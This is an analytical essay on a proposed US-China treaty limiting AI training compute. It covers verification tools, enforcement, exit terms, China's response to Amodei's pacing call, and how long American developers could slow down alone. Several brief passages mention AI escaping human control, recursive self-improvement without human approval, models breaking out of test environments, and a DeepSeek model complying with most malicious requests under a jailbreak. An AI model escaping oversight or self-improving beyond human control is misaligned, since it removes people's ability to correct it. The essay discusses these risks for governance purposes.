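In a short pause with a high limit, the hardest sites to find are too small to matter. Small sites matter much more under the proposed treaty, which sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. At that limit, 1,000 hidden chips could break the rule in 12 days, and 100 could do so in under four months. A stricter limit gives more protection if everyone complies, but is harder to verify.

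A party trying to cheat could try to link several small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each would match one site with 10,000 if they could work together without losing speed. They normally lose some speed because training requires chips to exchange large amounts of data. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken any compute limit, so the draft treaty bans research on them.

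More efficient algorithms would weaken the limit too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After six months, a developer could do with 10^26 FLOP what had taken 1.7 × 10^26, which is tolerable. After five years, the same 10^26 FLOP could do what had taken 243 times as much. The 16 chips that anyone may keep without monitoring would be as useful after about two and a half years as 256 were at the start. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

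For this reason, the treaty would restrict research on better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a long halt would fail without these restrictions.

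The ban on research is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A government can find a large data centre from the air, but a few people with ordinary computers can develop an algorithm in private. Officials would also have to decide whether a new method was mainly for safety or capability, even though many methods improve both. A promise to pause for six months could do without a research ban, though some progress would continue during the pause.

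### What the tools can do

Governments can already locate very large data centres, examine sales records and send inspectors into buildings. These methods would provide much of what is needed to check a six-month limit on the largest training runs, but they do not let an outsider confirm remotely what a chip is calculating.

Some methods can establish where a chip is. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that does this by measuring how long the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of it, since the signal has to travel both ways. This could help expose smuggling, but a chip in a permitted place can still be used for forbidden work.

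Chips that could prove what they were doing, or that would stop working unless both governments gave permission, remain a research goal. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that versions secure enough to resist a government would take two to five years to develop, but they count from 2025 because they had seen little progress by then. Until such chips exist, they want existing chips either monitored by on-site inspectors or switched off. In July 2026, Finke still assumed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments would have no way to halt one another's AI development remotely.

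Inspectors can more easily tell whether a data centre is training a model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions did, so inspectors could install cables that were too slow for training but fast enough for answering questions. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research, but a year later Amodei was describing models that helped to build their successors. Under a six-month limit on training alone, a company could spend the whole period using its current models to design the next one.

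### What could governments do about a breach?

A government could enforce a treaty on its own companies through the legal version of coordinated pausing, in which a regulator tells every developer to pause at the same time. But a regulator won't do this if its own government has decided to cheat on the treaty.

The mildest useful penalty against another government is to withhold chips or the equipment to make them. The draft treaty makes access to both a reward for joining. The United States already restricts China's access, though, so it would have to relax its controls before it could deter a breach by threatening to restore them. Economic sanctions could do more damage, but the United States and China trade so much that both would suffer.

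The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues goes further and would authorise force as a last resort. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

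Unlike Iran and Iraq, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government might not accept an attack on its most valuable companies as lawful enforcement, even if it had signed a treaty that allowed it. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on self-defence under the UN Charter, but many international lawyers think that right applies only when an armed attack has happened or is about to.

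The evidence could also be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival is cheating. Monitoring detects 80 percent of violations but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when the rival is honest. When an alarm sounds, the chance that the rival is cheating is only about 46 percent, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong more often than right.

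The draft's voting rules make this danger worse. The executive council must agree before it can punish anyone, so the United States or China could veto a penalty against itself. The other would then have to do nothing or act alone. Finke expects great powers without a remote shutdown to comply mainly to protect their reputations. In a dispute between the two strongest states, the most usable penalty may therefore be damage to reputation, much like the penalty already available among companies.

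### How could the agreement end?

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it also lets every party prepare for the limit to end. During a six-month limit, a company could build data centres, collect training data and test new methods on small models. The day after the limit expired, a company with 100,000 H100s could start a training run that would pass 10^26 FLOP within two weeks. If others need two months to discover a breach, only a penalty that outlasts the agreement can deter a breach in its last two months.

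A shared limit can change the parties' relative positions. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers had already reached the limit and Chinese developers had not, the Chinese could keep scaling up and close much of the gap. The United States would still have more chips and could use them to pull ahead again later. China would therefore gain most during the agreement and the United States when it ended, which could make the US government reluctant to extend it. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty.

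None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke examined set out conditions for recognising that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how an unhappy member can leave. For a compute limit, Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments agreed on the conditions by the end of the term, they would raise the limit in stages as developers met them. If not, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it lapse.

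It is hard to find a condition for ending the limit that is both meaningful and easy to check. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but a quiet period with limited models is little evidence of how safe stronger ones would be, and someone who wanted to prolong the limit could cause an accident on purpose. Governments could also ask a council of experts whether AI had become safe, but they might then reject its answer. Finke considers progress in safety the most accurate guide and leaves the new organisation to define exactly what counts as progress.

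A government might also want to leave early. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. So if a country outside the agreement began to build one, members could resume development before it overtook them. A member that left would keep its chips and could start a large training run as soon as the notice expired. The remaining members would have four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare to race.

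Scher and colleagues would require a country leaving the treaty to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would still face sanctions or attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would protect the remaining members if those members could enforce them, but no one could easily make the United States or China hand over its data centres. A government that expected to lose its AI industry by leaving openly might prefer to stay in the treaty and cheat.

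## Can developers in the United States and China cooperate without their governments?

American and Chinese developers could in principle agree to slow down before their governments do. None has announced such an agreement, and Chinese companies are probably not free to make one against their government's wishes. So far, developers in each country have made their own safety promises, and scientists from both countries have met privately. Amodei's call for pacing on 12 September 2026 showed that China was far from wanting further cooperation.

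### How China answered

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interests. The same day the state-owned newspaper China Daily compared the American executives' plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

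China's foreign ministry addressed the subject again on 15 September, saying that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone and that the whole world should take part in governing AI. An article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, reports both this reply and the ministry's earlier one. After the second reply, a Chinese developer could not easily have joined a pact among companies, even on better terms than Amodei's.

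Yet on 14 September China also published an updated AI safety framework that raises one of Amodei's main worries. An official standards body wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It warns that AI shows a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that the technology's speed and direction may exceed human control. The framework is guidance and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Still, Beijing evidently objected to the plan and its sponsors more than to their account of the danger. Even China Daily's editorial said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

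Chinese developers also had objections. NDTV Profit, relaying a report by Nikkei Asia, quotes an engineer on DeepSeek's V4.1 models who rejected a slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He appears to be Liu Shengyu, whose blog post of 13 September spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. Liu writes the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to match his ability at this within six months to a year. He reasons that other companies' models would end his career even if he held back, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

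The American employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described much the same trap. But Liu also fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, so he wants to supply it openly and cheaply to everyone. An agreement on pacing would have to restrict that kind of release.

Nikkei also counted 16 new models from ten leading Chinese companies in September. UDN explains that the count includes image and speech models but leaves out anything built on another company's model. The count is weak evidence about China's response to Amodei, because DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash two days before his essay appeared and companies must have spent months preparing most of the others. Many were small, cheap models. By another count in the same article, American companies released 59 models in the first nine months of the year, while China's eight main developers released 39 language models,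 all but two of them after March.

On 22 September, Alibaba announced that it intended to build a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as its flagship of the previous month. Chinese developers also have strong commercial reasons to keep improving their models, because they have many users but little revenue. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cites a report that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models do.

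### What Amodei wanted from China

In his essay, Amodei called for both coordination with China and measures to hold it back. He wanted Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres, theft of model weights and unauthorised distillation. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he expected these measures to widen America's lead significantly over three to five years. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

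These terms gave DeepSeek or Alibaba little reason to take part. A Chinese company that joined would slow its own work while its supply of chips shrank, and could expect to end the agreement further behind than it began. In a repeated game, a player keeps its word because continued cooperation is worth more to it than a race, but under Amodei's plan, cooperation would have become less valuable to the Chinese side every year.

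His reasoning makes more sense from the American side, because a country that is a year ahead can spend several months on safety and still be first. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argued that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and that talks with China would go best from that position. It also warned that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to skip safety work. All of this may be true, but China would have to accept a growing disadvantage before the talks begin.

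Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property. But he said they would become competition policy if they came to be judged by whether they slowed China down. In his second essay, which came out in November after the Chinese replies, Amodei still wanted the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

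Chinese readers also looked for signs that Anthropic itself was slowing down. Global Times listed Anthropic's recent deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale. The newspaper is a state outlet and not a neutral source, but in September Anthropic had promised only to admit evaluators. The company's six-week delay came two months later.

### Pledges and private talks

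Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments: Zhipu AI at the summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax afterwards. None of them was among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI assessed at the end of 2025.

More Chinese companies have made safety commitments at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of government ministries. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data, be more open about their systems and support research on frontier safety. These commitments resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023. Unlike the Seoul text, they did not commit any company to stop at a risk threshold.

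The pledges have had little visible effect. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results on whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it also cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In those tests, a DeepSeek model from May 2025 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. The best Chinese counterexample is the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which published a detailed framework with its own danger thresholds in July 2025 and then tested both Chinese and American models against it.

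Scientists have cooperated more than companies have. Since October 2023, researchers from China and the West have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Two and a half years later, Amodei's essay and China's updated framework raised the same concern within days of each other. Neither government has made the red lines into rules.

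Other Track II talks have been more modest. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which has produced an agreed glossary of terms. The *Financial Times* reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. Those meetings came closest to direct contact between American developers and China, but most of the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the meetings. No company is known to have promised anything as a result.

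The Pugwash scientists had the most influence when they suggested ways to check that promises were kept. Scientists in the AI dialogues have agreed on what to forbid but have made less progress on how to check that developers comply.

### The dispute over distillation

American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying their work, which makes cooperation harder. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI and US officials have made similar accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the objection is to doing this without permission.

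Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic to a US Senate committee, said that since September 2025 the company had barred access to Claude from China and by majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. As a side effect, Chinese developers cannot openly run safety tests on Claude like those OpenAI ran in the summer of 2025.

Protection against copying can also get in the way of safety work. A record of how a model reasons through a problem helps outside researchers spot deception, but it is also excellent training material for a rival. Two American companies can deal with this by contract, because either could sue the other in a court that both accept. Anthropic would have little hope of enforcing such a contract against DeepSeek in China. The US government has done little to enforce the prohibition on copying either. NDTV reports that by September the Trump administration had refrained from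 sanctioning companies it believed had systematically distilled American models.

### How long could American companies slow down alone?

If Chinese developers will not join a pact, American developers could still slow down on their own for a while. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

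If every American developer stopped improving its models and Chinese progress continued unchanged, Chinese companies would reach the American level in about seven months. If the Americans continued at half speed, the gap would shrink by half a month every month and close in about 14 months. In general, the lead lasts G/(c − s) months, where G is the present gap in months, and c and s are the Chinese and American speeds as fractions of today's. If c is no larger than s, Chinese companies never catch up.

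| | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed | China at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developers stop | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| American developers go at half speed | 14 months | 28 months | Never catches up |

A halt by American companies would also delay the danger, but only by the length of their lead. If that lead is seven months, and the first model able to escape human control is three months of progress beyond today's best American model, an American company would build it in three months without a halt. With a halt, a Chinese company would build it in ten months. The delay is useful if researchers find better safeguards in time and Chinese developers adopt them, but otherwise the halt mainly changes which country builds the model.

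Recent estimates of the gap are lower than the average. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have been four months behind since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. If the gap is four months, every finite figure in the table falls by more than 40 percent.

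### Would Chinese progress continue unchanged?

Developers in the United States and China probably can't cooperate without their governments, because Chinese developers benefit from being behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. They can distil American models, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip or spies. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

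If American developers halted completely, Chinese developers would have fewer and fewer American advances left to learn from. They might keep up their speed at first, while they absorbed existing advances, and then slow down as they caught up. If their average speed fell by half, the American lead would last 14 months instead of seven.

If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap between the two countries' models might hardly change. But, as ChinaTalk points out, the delay would not slow capability growth inside American laboratories. It could even make the race more dangerous, since outsiders would not have seen the most capable models.

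China's smaller supply of chips is the other reason to doubt that its progress would continue unchanged. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, American developers could give up much of their compute without falling back far. If each step takes ten times as much compute, a company that gives up half of its compute loses about 0.3 of a step, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3.

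China's dependence on foreign chips may not last through a long slowdown. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, because Chinese chips are hard to mass-produce and have less reliable software. But in September 2026, according to UDN, the Chinese companies iFlytek and China Telecom released models trained and run on domestic chips.

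ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, and might therefore regulate its companies without an agreement with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would affect the race by only 1 or 2 percent. Both arguments are persuasive for testing requirements and delays of a few months, but neither shows that American companies could stop for years without losing their lead, since Chinese researchers would have strong reason to make the next discoveries in that time.

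### Are the companies free to agree?

An American developer can slow down without its government's approval, since no general law requires it to train a new model. It has much less freedom to make a deal with a Chinese rival. Apart from the antitrust problem, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu AI on its trade blacklist in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it controlled technology. Published research is exempt, and so is much of the work of international standards bodies. Anthropic could therefore work with Zhipu on a public safety test more easily than it could privately warn Zhipu about a technical flaw.

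American companies can also defy their government openly, though they risk punishment. When Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms in early 2026, the department labelled it a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

A Chinese company in a similar dispute would have far less protection. Chinese developers must register with regulators before they offer a chatbot to the public, and most large companies contain a Communist Party organisation. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. The following year they fined Alibaba, which he also co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. An AI company that signed a pacing pact against the foreign ministry's advice would have to expect similar treatment.

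Chinese developers, unlike American ones, would almost certainly have to follow their government rather than act ahead of it. A Chinese company could perhaps slow down quietly, but its rivals would have no promise to rely on, and a foreign evaluator could not work inside the company for long without official consent. The government could also redirect chips and contracts to another leading developer. If Beijing decided on a slowdown, however, it could probably impose one on all the leading Chinese developers faster than Congress could pass a law.

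### Who should act first?

The argument for letting companies begin is that American ones can do so now and lose only a tolerable part of their lead. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Early action would let evaluators practise on real training runs before a treaty depended on their work. It would also give people like Liu some evidence that the race can be stopped. But the American companies would be using up a lead they could not be sure of rebuilding.

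In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) starts with governments instead, arguing that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries. Only a government can make that threat or credibly offer to withdraw it, because companies don't control export licences. But neither government wants to start. Alberto describes Trump and Xi as the holders of the two keys, and Trump answered Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI wins".

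A longer lead over China gives American companies more time to slow down alone. Finke expects a leading state that cares mainly about safety to use a longer lead to insist that a treaty's limits stay in place until the danger has really fallen, even if that is hard to check. But the further behind China is, the more it would lose from a freeze and the less likely it is to sign. Anthropic's plan to build a longer lead first and negotiate afterwards would therefore help American companies slow down but make a slowdown that included China less likely.

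Some people would reduce the number of parties by merging the Western developers into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines the idea in detail. A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain separate companies. The combined compute might produce a longer lead, which the project could later use to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model, or even blockading Taiwan to cut off chips. It might also be politically impossible for a project founded to beat China to stop at the critical moment.

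Forethought stresses its uncertainty but guesses that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give one organisation, closely tied to the US government, enormous power. Competing companies can expose one another's malpractice and compete on safety. A common rule for separate companies would keep those advantages while removing much of the pressure to race. In Gan's model, such a rule lowered the risk far more than cutting the number of companies did.

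Companies and governments could also act at the same time. American developers would begin with delays shorter than China's lag, while the two governments used their new official dialogue to authorize named laboratories to exchange technical information. Sun suggests starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither country wants. A shared test for whether a model can break out of its test environment would address one such risk, and a Chinese developer could take part without agreeing to limit how fast it develops models. Recursive self-improvement is the more important subject, since Amodei and the Chinese framework both name it, but it would be a much harder place to start because each side would have to show the other how much of its researchers' work its models were already doing.
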